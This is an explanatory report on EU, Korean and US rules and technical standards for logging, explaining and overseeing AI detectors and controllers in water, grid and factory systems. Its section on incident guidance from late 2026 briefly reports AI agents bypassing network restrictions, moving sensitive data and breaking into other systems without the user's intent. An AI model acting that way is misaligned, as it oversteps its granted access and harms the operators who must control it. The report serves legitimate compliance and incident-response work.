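Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, and Annex III lists many of these. Under point 2, AI is high-risk if its supplier intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity (reproduced from the consolidated law in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*). That list doesn't include factories, so AI on an assembly line is high-risk only if it falls under another entry or under product legislation, such as the rules on machinery.

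In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component in Article 3(14). A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The new Article 6(1a) excludes AI that serves only non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety (Article 6(1b)). A pump controller sold as a way to save energy is therefore still covered if its failure would create that danger.

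Recital 55 of the AI Act limits safety components to those that protect infrastructure or people directly but that the infrastructure can function without. It also excludes components "solely for cybersecurity purposes". Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't bind them the way articles do, and no article of the Act contains the cybersecurity exclusion. A court would probably still follow it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also follows it, but the draft is not binding. It dates from May 2026, before the new definition, so a final version could differ.

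The draft narrows the category further by treating infrastructure AI as high-risk only if the organisation using it is a critical entity, meaning one that a Member State has identified under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, (EU) 2022/2557. A small town's waterworks may not be one. A company that has been identified can keep its status confidential and write compliance with the AI Act into its purchase contracts.

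According to the draft, the assessment should also consider whether an independent backup system could prevent the harm. The float switch in the water tank is such a system, so the detector's supplier may have no duty to make the output interpretable.

Some of the draft's examples are hard to reconcile. The draft classifies an AI system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data and supports decisions about load distribution or shutdowns, but not if it detects them for an operator to check, because it then only enriches the operator's decision. Yet according to the draft, human involvement has no effect on whether a system's purpose puts it in a high-risk category. A supplier of a process detector for waterworks would struggle to tell which example applies.

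Article 6(3) exempts a system covered by Annex III from high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares material for a human assessment. The supplier must then document why the system qualifies and register it under Article 6(4). The exemption never applies to AI that profiles people.

### What Articles 12, 13 and 14 require

In the AI Act, the supplier of a system is the "provider" and the organisation that uses it is the "deployer". The provider must ensure that the system meets the requirements in Articles 12 to 14 before selling it.

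Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks, monitor the system in operation and follow its performance after sale. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

The Act does not require these logs to contain the readings behind each decision. Article 12(3) sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. A list of alarm times and scores might therefore satisfy Article 12, although nobody could recompute an alarm from it. Storing the readings as well would take about 5 gigabytes for six months, at the 29 megabytes a day estimated earlier. That fits easily on a gateway, but it is more than a thousand times the memory of the largest Siemens controller in the earlier table.

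Article 13 comes closest to requiring explanations. A system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and its instructions must state its accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances in which it may cause harm. But under Article 13(3)(b)(iv), the instructions need to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A provider could probably comply with an interpretable model, an attribution method, or perhaps an opaque model with very good instructions. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards meant to settle such questions were late.

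Article 13(3)(e) requires the instructions to state what computing power and hardware the system needs. If a provider advertises explanations, a buyer could reasonably ask what those requirements are with the explanation routine running.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it in a safe state. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26(2)). Article 14(4)(c) mentions "interpretation tools and methods" for interpreting output, but only as an example of what to take into account.

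None of the three articles specifies how accurate an explanation must be. A ranking that usually puts the wrong component first could still count as an interpretation tool, although a provider that knew the error rate would have good reason to disclose it as one of the system's limitations.

### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but shortly before that date the European Union postponed them because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. Under Article 113, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product.

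Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. Recital 39 of the amendment extends this to later copies of the same type and model. If a supplier sells its first unit in November 2027, it can keep selling that model without meeting the requirements as long as the design stays the same. Since OT equipment often lasts 10 to 15 years, some plants could be running exempt systems in the 2040s. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which could include a town that runs its own waterworks.

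It is unclear whether retraining a detector, for example after a plant replaces a pump, counts as a significant design change. It would be odd if retraining alone brought an old system under the Act. A supplier would have a weaker case for keeping the exemption if it changed the type of model or let the detector close valves.

### A detector that only warns of intrusions

A network detector that alerts security staff to suspicious traffic is not high-risk. The draft guidelines give a nearly identical example, a tool that analyses an electricity grid's network traffic, alerts people to possible intrusions and runs independently of the systems that control the grid. The supplier of such a detector therefore has no duty under Articles 12 to 14 to log its alarms or make them interpretable.

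Process detectors are harder to classify. The detector on the water tank reacts to faulty sensors as well as to attacks. If the supplier also sells it as a way to prevent overflows, its purpose is no longer solely cybersecurity. Two suppliers of the same model could therefore have different duties if they describe its purpose differently.

A detector that can act on its own may also lose the exemption. If it wrongly cuts a controller off from the network, the plant may become dangerous, and Article 6(1b) covers AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties, so the operator should ask the supplier whether the intended purpose still covers automatic action before enabling it.

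### A model that controls water pressure

A water main can burst if the pressure is too high and let in contaminated water if it is too low. Both recital 55 and the draft guidelines give water-pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component. A model that controls the pressure may not fit recital 55, which describes safety components as things the infrastructure can function without, because the network may need the model to function. But the amended Article 3(14) covers any component whose failure endangers people, and an article takes precedence over a recital. The supplier should therefore expect the model to be classed as high-risk, unless the company using it is not a critical entity or independent protection would prevent the harm.

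From December 2027, the supplier of a new model would have to provide logs, instructions and a way to override it. The water company would have to assign trained staff and retain the logs it controls. Neither would have to compute an attribution each time the model changed the pressure, and staff could not read them all if the model adjusted a pump every few seconds.

The AI Act gives the company's customers no right to an explanation. Article 86 gives such a right to people affected by a decision based on a high-risk system from Annex III, but the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page excludes systems "listed under point 2 thereof", which covers critical infrastructure. If the model reduces the pressure in one district and a dialysis patient at home can't get treatment, the patient can't use Article 86 to find out why. The exclusion may be for security, since explanations can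 help an attacker, but the article gives no reason for it. Article 27, which requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, also exempts critical infrastructure.

### A tool that flags an employee's behaviour

Suppose the water company also uses software that scores employees' logins and file access. It flags an engineer who often connected to PLCs at night in March. The company suspends the engineer, whose job may now depend on the explanation for the flag.

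Point 4(b) of Annex III covers AI that monitors and evaluates the behaviour of workers. The European Commission counts potential adherence to workplace rules as behaviour and gives employee risk profiling as an example, but it excludes tools that an employer uses only to protect its property and assets. If the security team uses the flags only to look for stolen passwords, the tool may fall outside point 4(b). Once managers use the flags for appraisals or discipline, the tool is probably high-risk, and the supplier can't use the exemption in Article 6(3) because the tool profiles people.

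If the tool is high-risk, the employer has to tell workers and their representatives before using it (Article 26(7)). Article 86 entitles the engineer to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This right has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the right depends on the system being high-risk, and the classification rules are in the postponed sections, so the engineer probably can't rely on it before December 2027. Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs (2025) has already commissioned a manual to help businesses answer requests for explanations.

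The engineer already has rights under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if software alone made the decision. Under Article 22, people generally have the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but even then people can demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The employer normally has one month to answer.

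On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) what this information must include. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so providing a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

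That is a counterfactual explanation, and it suits the engineer's case well. The company might state that the software counted 14 night-time connections in March and would not have raised a flag for five or fewer. The company has up to a month to compute this on an office computer, so efficiency does not justify withholding it.

Accuracy could be a bigger problem, because the Court asked for the principles "actually applied" and a post-hoc explanation may not reflect them. If LIME gives two different answers for the same flag, the employer can hardly present either as the reason for the suspension. Rudin's argument for interpretable models is therefore stronger here than for a tank alarm, where an operator can catch a wrong suggestion by checking a gauge.

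The employer may object that the exact limits are trade secrets or that disclosing them would help a real intruder. The Court ruled that trade secrecy does not justify an automatic refusal. The employer must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

Employers often have a manager confirm the decision, which may take it outside Article 22, but a signature alone may not be enough. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), the Court held that computing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. That case involved two separate companies, so its application to a tool and a manager at the same employer is less certain. Still, an employer whose manager always follows the tool's flags would have a weak argument that Article 22 does not apply.

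If the manager really does weigh the evidence, Article 86 of the AI Act could still require an explanation, because it covers decisions based on an AI system's output even if they aren't fully automated. Article 86(3) limits this right to cases where EU law doesn't already provide it. The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc concludes that Article 86 matters only where people have no right to an explanation under the GDPR. From December 2027, an employer that uses a high-risk tool for a decision with significant effects should therefore expect to explain that decision under either the GDPR or the AI Act.

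### What machines have to record

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and is more specific about records than the AI Act. Section 1.2.1 of its Annex III covers control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for one year. A log of interventions in the safety software and of the versions uploaded must cover five years. These records serve only to show an authority, at its reasoned request, that the machine meets the requirements, so an injured worker can't use this section to demand them.

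The cost depends on how much detail "data on the decision-making process" includes. Suppose a robot's safety controller reads 51 values every 10 milliseconds, at four bytes each:

51 × 4 bytes × 100 per second ≈ 20 kilobytes per second ≈ 640 gigabytes a year

If it stores only the ten seconds around each of 100 interventions a day, the total falls to about 7 gigabytes. The shorter record would show why the robot stopped, but not why it failed to stop for someone standing in front of it. A manufacturer could add ten seconds from every emergency stop and collision, which would take little extra space.

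Section 1.1.6 of the regulation also requires a machine with self-evolving behaviour to communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way where relevant, "such as what it is going to do and why". A robot could do this with a short message such as "stopping: person in work area". An attribution over 51 inputs would be much harder to understand and would probably arrive too late.

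It is unclear whether a model that stops learning before delivery counts as self-evolving, which matters because most industrial models are fixed once in use. The European Union has also moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act, so most of the Act no longer applies to it directly. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including those on logging, transparency and oversight, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

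### Whether the cybersecurity laws require explanations

Neither of the EU's two main cybersecurity laws requires anyone to explain an AI model's output. The NIS2 Directive, (EU) 2022/2555, covers organisations in sectors such as energy and drinking water, mostly medium-sized or larger ones. Article 21 requires them to manage security risks and handle incidents. Recital 51 encourages the use of AI to detect attacks, but the organisations choose which detector to use.

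Organisations do have to explain incidents. Under Article 23, an organisation must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month of that notification. The early warning must state, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects a malicious act. Attribution scores alone can't show whether an act was malicious. The final report must give the type of threat or the likely root cause. An attribution could help investigators find the cause, and a month is plenty of time to compute one.

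The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, applies to manufacturers of hardware and software. Its main requirements start on 11 December 2027. Annex I requires products to record and monitor relevant internal activity, such as access to data or changes to functions, and to let users opt out. A detector's log would show who raised the alarm threshold but not why an alarm went off. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents.

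The Cyber Resilience Act puts intrusion detection systems in the stricter of its two classes of "important" products, so an outside body normally has to assess them before sale. A detector that falls outside the AI Act's transparency rules therefore still normally needs an independent assessment, which covers its security but not its reasoning. Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can also satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements in Article 15, but not the requirements in Articles 12 to 14.

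### South Korea and the United States

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Its "high-impact" category includes AI systems for energy supply and drinking water that may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights (Article 2). The Act has no express exception for cybersecurity, but a detector that only alerts security staff may not affect people enough to count as high-impact.

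Article 34 requires businesses to have a plan for explaining a high-impact system's final results, the main criteria behind them and an overview of the training data, as far as technically feasible. Article 3 adds the basic principle that affected people should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation, as far as is technically and reasonably possible. Unlike Article 86 of the EU's Act, this principle makes no exception for water or electricity.

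The feasibility condition could matter for small devices. If a PLC with 2 kilobytes of memory can't compute SHAP values, the supplier should still have to explain the result with a method that needs less computation, such as a ranking by reconstruction error. The duty falls on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it, so a waterworks that only buys a detector may be a user to whom the supplier owes information. Fines are limited to 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

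The United States has no general federal law that requires explanations of AI decisions in infrastructure. The closest rule for detectors is CIP-015-1, a grid reliability standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved in June 2025. It requires utilities to monitor traffic inside the protected networks of their most important grid systems, in case an intruder has already passed the outer defences.

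Under requirement R1, a utility has to collect network data, detect anomalous activity and evaluate it to decide what to do next. R2 requires the utility to keep data on anomalous activity at least until it has finished dealing with that activity, and R3 requires it to protect the data against unauthorised deletion or change. The utility can use machine learning or fixed rules, and it doesn't have to explain how the detector reached its result. Somebody still has to evaluate each anomaly, which is much easier if the alarm names the device and the unusual connection. Control centres have to comply by 1 October 2028, and other covered sites by 1 October 2030. The standard doesn't apply to waterworks.

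Some states have gone further. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires organisations to write a risk management policy if AI wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility, but it includes no right to an explanation. California's privacy regulations are more useful to the suspended engineer. From 1 January 2027, larger companies that replace human judgment with automated technology in significant decisions, including suspensions and dismissals, must explain on request how the technology reached its result and how they used that result. As under the GDPR, whether this duty applies depends largely on whether a person really made the decision.

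### The legal duties compared

The dates are when the duties begin to apply to new systems. The NIS2 entry depends on national laws, which some countries adopted late.

| Law | System covered | What must be explained or recorded | To whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12–14 and 26 | High-risk safety components in critical infrastructure | Event logs, kept for at least six months; instructions for interpreting output; means of human oversight | Deployer and its staff; authorities on request | 2 December 2027 |
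| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Other high-risk systems in Annex III, such as employee monitoring | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Affected person | Formally 2 August 2026; in practice probably 2 December 2027 |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects on a person | Procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Affected person | 25 May 2018 |
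| Machinery Regulation, Annex III | Machines with self-evolving behaviour | Data on safety decisions, for one year; planned actions and reasons, where relevant | Authorities for the data; machine operators for the planned actions | 20 January 2027 |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Any system involved in a significant incident | Severity, impact and likely root cause of the incident | National authority or incident response team | 18 October 2024 |
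| Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I and Article 14 | Hardware and software products, including detectors | Relevant internal activity; exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Users for activity logs; incident response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency for reports | 11 December 2027; reports since 11 September 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Articles 3 and 34 | High-impact AI, including energy and drinking water | Results, main criteria and overview of training data, as far as feasible | Users and affected people | 22 January 2026 |
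| NERC CIP-015-1 | Internal networks of important grid systems | Data on anomalous network activity | The utility's own staff; auditors | 1 October 2028 or 2030 |
| California's privacy regulations | Automated decisions about people, including employees | How the technology reached its result and how the company used it | Affected person | 1 January 2027 |

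## What do security agencies and technical standards ask for?

Security agencies and standards bodies recommend explaining AI decisions in industrial control systems, but they rarely require it. They ask more firmly for logs, tests, human oversight and a way to run the plant without the AI. None of the main documents seems to set a number for how accurate an explanation must be, how soon it must arrive or how much computation it may take. The documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

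### The joint guidance on AI in OT

CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and their partners published the most specific advice in December 2025. The guidance lists lack of explainability as one of the risks of using AI in OT. If staff can't follow a model's reasoning, they struggle to find and correct its errors, so recovery takes longer and safety may suffer.

CISA advises operators to ask for AI outputs with clear documentation of how the system reached them and, where possible, to explore interpretable models or tools that make decisions easier to understand. But explanation tools mainly help developers understand their own models, and CISA calls it "an open question" whether they are adequate for OT. Results on plant data give reason to doubt it, since the component ranked highest is often the wrong one. A plant can still try out a tool without relying on it, but a supplier can't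 cite the guidance as evidence that SHAP is ready for a control room.

Explanation also seems to be a lower priority than other safeguards. The US National Security Agency, which co-authored the guidance, highlighted six measures when announcing it (NSA, 2025). These included human involvement in critical decisions and fail-safe mechanisms, but not explanation.

Some of the advice makes explanation less necessary. CISA tells operators to consider whether an established technology meets their needs before using AI. For the water tank, comparing the level with inflow and outflow might be enough. CISA also wants staff to learn to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as a temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. An operator can do that quickly only if the alarm includes something specific to check.

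The advice on language models is stricter. CISA says they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can make up plausible but false information. This advice doesn't clearly rule out a system like Klymenko's, in which statistical detectors choose the cause and the language model only puts it into words. But an operator may make a safety decision based on that wording, so checking the text matters as much as choosing the model. Language models have improved since December 2025, and a plant that wants to use one should test a current model.

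CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of operational technology, especially if they take part in control, and that using the cloud can add delay. It gives no limit in milliseconds because the requirements vary so much between sectors. It tells operators to test for delay before deployment, first on simple test equipment and later on realistic systems with real hardware. Engineers should also run the explanation routine during these tests, preferably with several alarms at once, because a detector that meets its deadline when running alone may miss it when the same processor also has to explain ten alarms.

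### What to record, and when to switch the AI off

CISA is more definite about records. Operators should log the inputs and outputs of AI components so that people can trace decisions for compliance and forensic analysis. The AI should also have its own identity in the log. If a detector closes the inlet valve through the same account as the PLC's control program, an investigator can't tell which one closed it, however good the explanation is.

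CISA wants operators to know in which states a system fails, how many false positives and false negatives to expect, and how the number of false positives compares with the number of real events. For the detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about nine in ten alarms were false. Operators need this information to decide how seriously to take an alarm, but an explanation of a single alarm doesn't contain it.

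Operators should also set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control if the AI performs badly. CISA leaves the numbers to them. Suppose the water company expects three false alarms a day and decides to switch the detector off after any day with ten or more. If false alarms occur independently of one another, the probability of such a day is

P(10 or more, when the average is 3) ≈ 0.0011

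The company would then switch off a healthy detector about once every two and a half years. In practice, alarms often come in groups, so this would happen more often, and the company should set the threshold using its own records. An attacker could also cause false alarms to get the detector switched off. Staff should look into a sudden rise in alarms before switching the detector off, and a list of the components behind each alarm would help them do so.

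CISA advises buyers to sign contracts that spell out a product's AI features, let the operator disable them, and require the supplier to report signs that the AI can give improper advice. The reporting requirement could also cover explanations, since a buyer could reasonably count explanations that often name the wrong component as improper advice.

### NIST's four principles, applied to the tank alarm

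NIST's most direct treatment of the subject is the report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. In it, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) propose four principles for systems that have to be explainable: explanation, meaningful, explanation accuracy and knowledge limits. They accept that some systems may not need explanations.

The explanation principle only requires a system to supply evidence or reasons for its output or its process. The attribution scores for the tank alarm would satisfy it even if they were incorrect, because it sets no standard of quality. Since "process" includes documentation about the system, a good manual might be enough.

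An explanation is meaningful if its intended audience understands it. The operator at 03:12 needs to know that the reported level doesn't match the flows. The engineer who investigates the next day needs the squared gaps, the threshold and the model version. Phillips and colleagues add that people's needs change with experience. A new operator may need directions to the local gauge, while one who has seen the alarm fifty times may need only the name of the sensor.

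Explanation accuracy means that the explanation reflects how the system reached its output, whether or not that output is right. For example, if a drifted inflow meter triggers an intrusion alarm when there is no attack, the alarm is false, but an explanation that points to the inflow reading is accurate. A detector can also correctly report an attack while LIME names the wrong input.

For the simple tank detector, an engineer can test the explanation by replacing one reading at a time with its predicted value. The alarm threshold is 0.001.

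| Reading replaced with its prediction | Error | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0023 | Yes |
| Tank level | 0.0002 | No |
| Inflow | 0.0023 | Yes |
| Outflow | 0.0022 | Yes |

Only replacing the level stops the alarm, so the explanation is right about what triggered the detector, though it may be wrong about the cause of the incident. If the detector uses past readings, the software also has to rerun the model after each replacement, since the predictions may change. Phillips and colleagues do not prescribe such a test. They note that researchers were still developing measures of explanation accuracy, and they want these measures to be flexible because a short explanation for a layperson has to leave things out.

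Under the knowledge limits principle, a system should operate only in conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output. In an example from Phillips and colleagues, a bird classifier given a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird instead of guessing a species.

This principle is hard to apply to anomaly detectors, because an attack also produces readings unlike the training data. A detector that withheld its output whenever the readings looked unfamiliar would raise no alarm during the attacks it is meant to detect. A better approach is to keep the alarm and add a warning when the plant is in a known state that the training data did not cover. After the town replaces its pump, for example, the screen could show that the detector has not been retrained for the new one. An engineer can enter this by hand, so the warning takes almost no computation.

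### NIST's risk framework and the planned profile for infrastructure

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists "explainable and interpretable" as a characteristic of trustworthy AI, along with others such as safety, security and reliability. NIST does not expect every characteristic to matter in every setting. Elsewhere in the framework, it recommends that organisations explain, validate and document their models.

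NIST and CISA use "explainability" differently. CISA uses it for the reasoning behind an individual decision. In NIST's framework, explainability concerns how a system works, and interpretability concerns what its output means to the user. For the tank, a description of how the detector predicts readings and measures the gaps would provide explainability in NIST's sense. Telling the operator that the level doesn't match the flows, and that the sensor may be broken or under attack, would provide interpretability. A buyer whose contract says only "the detector must be explainable" could therefore receive just a manual on how the detector works. A contract that describes what should appear on the operator's screen would be safer.

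NIST's framework acknowledges that organisations may have to choose between predictive accuracy and interpretability. According to NIST, analysis can reveal this trade-off but can't resolve it, because the right choice depends on the values at stake. NIST also leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. This is reasonable for a framework that covers everything from hiring to power stations, but it gives a plant engineer little to test against. NIST is revising the framework.

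A version for infrastructure may be more specific. In April 2026, the concept note *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The note lists explainability among the sector's stringent requirements, along with deterministic behaviour, fail-safe operation and graceful degradation (losing functions gradually instead of all at once). The profile is meant to offer practical, measurable steps and to address old equipment and limited resources. One example in the note is a diagnostic assistant that gives traceable, auditable reasons for its recommendations.

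If the profile asks for both explainability and deterministic behaviour, methods that use random samples could be a problem. Engineers can make LIME or Kernel SHAP produce the same answer each time by fixing the random seed, but this doesn't reduce the error from using too few samples.

NIST does not seem to have published a draft of the profile by early December 2026. On its *Concept Note* page, NIST invites operators and suppliers to join a group that will give feedback, so a utility that wants limits on explanation delay or error could propose them through that group.

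NIST also published a draft update of its general *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* in September 2026, and the comment period ended on 30 November. The list of changes in the announcement includes more on network monitoring and detection but doesn't mention AI or explanations.

### Incident guidance from late 2026

US agencies have recently begun to address incidents that AI itself causes. In October 2026, NIST, NSA, CISA and others published ten practices for preparing for and responding to them. NSA (2026) describes these incidents as AI agents taking significant actions that the user did not intend, such as bypassing network restrictions, moving sensitive data or breaking into other systems. The agencies now use the term "super intelligence", apparently for AI systems in general.

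The practices are for organisations that train and evaluate AI models, so they don't cover how a waterworks should handle a detector's alarm. They could matter to a supplier that tests an AI agent for use in plants.

According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report from a May workshop on incident management also covers attacks on AI systems and harm from malfunctions. A detector that wrongly cuts a controller off from the network would be one such malfunction. NIST lists evidence collection and an update of its incident response guidelines as future work, so it may still give detailed advice on what evidence a plant should save.

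Japan's AI Safety Institute connects explanation directly to incident response, arguing that existing frameworks don't deal adequately with "unobservable decision rationales". If responders can't see why an AI system acted, they may misjudge how far the problem extends and shut down more than necessary. At a waterworks, for example, staff might switch off every detector when only one had received bad data. This is a good argument for being able to inspect a system during an incident, but a log of inputs might be enough to find the bad data, without any attribution.

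### IEC 62443 and the security of control systems

IEC 62443 is the main series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. Part 3-3, published in 2013, sets requirements for whole systems. It requires them to produce audit records of security-relevant events but not to explain a detector's output. Each record must include the event's time, source, type and result.

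For the tank, the plant might record that the detector raised an alarm at 03:12 because the error exceeded the threshold. A plant that follows CISA's advice would also store the inputs and so have better evidence than this standard requires.

Under Part 3-3, security measures normally must not interfere with essential functions, such as control and functional safety, and a system must be able to limit the resources that its security functions use. Neither requirement mentions explanation, but both would reasonably apply to a routine that explains security alarms on a PLC. An engineer could comply by giving the routine a fixed share of each cycle, such as the 2 milliseconds in the earlier budget, or by moving it to a gateway.

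### IEC 61508 and AI in functional safety

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for the functional safety of electronic control and protection equipment. It matters for a detector mainly if the plant relies on the detector to prevent harm. Even if the float switch protects the tank by itself, engineers have to show that the detector can't interfere with the switch.

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels. For a protective function that rarely has to act, level 1 requires that it fail fewer than 1 in 10 times it is needed. The limit is ten times stricter at each higher level, reaching 1 in 10,000 at level 4. These limits are mainly useful for hardware that fails at random. A trained model that misses an attack will usually miss it again given the same readings, so the error is a systematic fault. The standard deals with systematic faults mostly by requiring careful development,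 documentation, testing and independent assessment, with stricter methods at higher levels.

The standard requires design methods that help developers and others understand the design, but it does not require an explanation of each decision. 15 readable rules are easier to understand than a neural network. The 2010 edition also advises against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4.

Could test results replace an understandable design? Suppose a supplier wants to show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous events. If the detector catches every event in the test, the number of events n has to satisfy

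0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299

A plant attacked once a year would need three centuries to record that many attacks. The supplier can simulate attacks instead, but the simulations may not resemble real attacks. Test results alone are therefore weak evidence that a detector can provide protection by itself. They are more useful for an advisory detector, because other protection remains in place if it misses an attack.

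ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in functional safety, in 2024. It sorts uses of AI by how much influence the system has on safety, and AI technologies by how well existing safety standards apply to them. It discusses transparency and explainability as factors in the risk, but as a technical report it contains no requirements. One measure it describes is having a conventional function supervise the AI and keep its actions within safe limits. For the tank, a few lines of ordinary PLC code could reject any set point above 80%, whatever the model recommends, and an engineer could check that code without understanding the model.

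ISO and IEC have been working on a follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to set requirements on this subject. It could become the more important document for suppliers who want to use AI in a safety function.

### Standards on explainability and AI security

ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, is the international document devoted to explainability. It describes explanation methods and helps organisations match them to different people's needs over a system's life. A supplier could use it to justify giving operators a short reason and developers a full attribution. But it is guidance and doesn't require a plant to explain anything, so a supplier's claim to have followed it would give a buyer only weak evidence that the explanations are right.

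The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) sets out baseline security requirements for AI in ETSI TS 104 223, which uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Operators of AI systems *shall* log system and user actions to support investigations. Developers *should* make it easy for people to assess the outputs they are responsible for, and explainable outputs are one way to do this. An organisation could therefore meet the baseline with good logs and no explanations, provided that people had another way to assess the outputs.

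CISA recommends this document and two related ETSI reports, a guide to AI security and a report on the data supply chain. It also cautions that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT, and that operators have to judge for themselves whether a standard applies to OT.

### Why there is no pass mark for explanations

The table summarises what each document asks for. "Other evidence" means evidence that can support trust in a system when nobody explains its individual decisions.

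| Document | Explanation of AI decisions | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on AI in OT | Recommended where possible | Logs of inputs and outputs, tests, human review |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Recommended, depending on context | Documentation and realistic tests |
| NIST's four principles | Expected of systems that have to be explainable | Information about the process, including documentation |
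| IEC 62443-3-3 | Absent | Audit records and security monitoring |
| IEC 61508 | Absent for single decisions; the design must be understandable | Development records, tests, independent assessment |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Discussed as a risk factor | Supervision by conventional software |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Main subject, as guidance | Not its purpose |
| ETSI TS 104 223 | Recommended as one way to help people assess outputs | Logs, monitoring of performance |

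In this guidance, CISA and NIST set no threshold for how accurate AI explanations must be, how long they may take or how much computation they may use, and the standards don't appear to either. IEC 61508 sets numerical limits on failures of safety functions. CISA's guidance includes an invented example about predicting generator failures, with targets such as 25% less downtime and at most 80% of network bandwidth for collecting data. For alarms, the example requires only that false ones be rare and that each alarm come with enough context to act on.

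A single limit would not suit every system. A ten-second delay is acceptable for an intrusion that has lasted a day but too long for a tank about to overflow. Accuracy is even harder to regulate, because a top-five ranking covers about a tenth of the components in a plant with 51 but half of those in a plant with ten. However, a standards body could prescribe how suppliers measure and report accuracy and delay without setting a pass mark. Buyers could then compare products, which they can't do if every supplier chooses its own test.

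Until then, a plant has to write its own limits into the contract. The water company might require that the manipulated component appears in the top five in 80% of test manipulations, that the explanation reaches the screen within ten seconds even with ten simultaneous alarms, and that the PLC never exceeds its cycle time. The last two are easy to check with a clock. For the first, the number of tests matters. The approximate margin of error at 95% confidence is

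1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) ≈ 0.08 for 100 tests

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) ≈ 0.04 for 400 tests

With 100 tests, a result of 75% would therefore not prove that the supplier had missed the 80% target. The company should also choose the manipulations itself and include small changes and manipulations of on/off valves, since a supplier could easily reach 80% in tests that use large changes to sensor readings.
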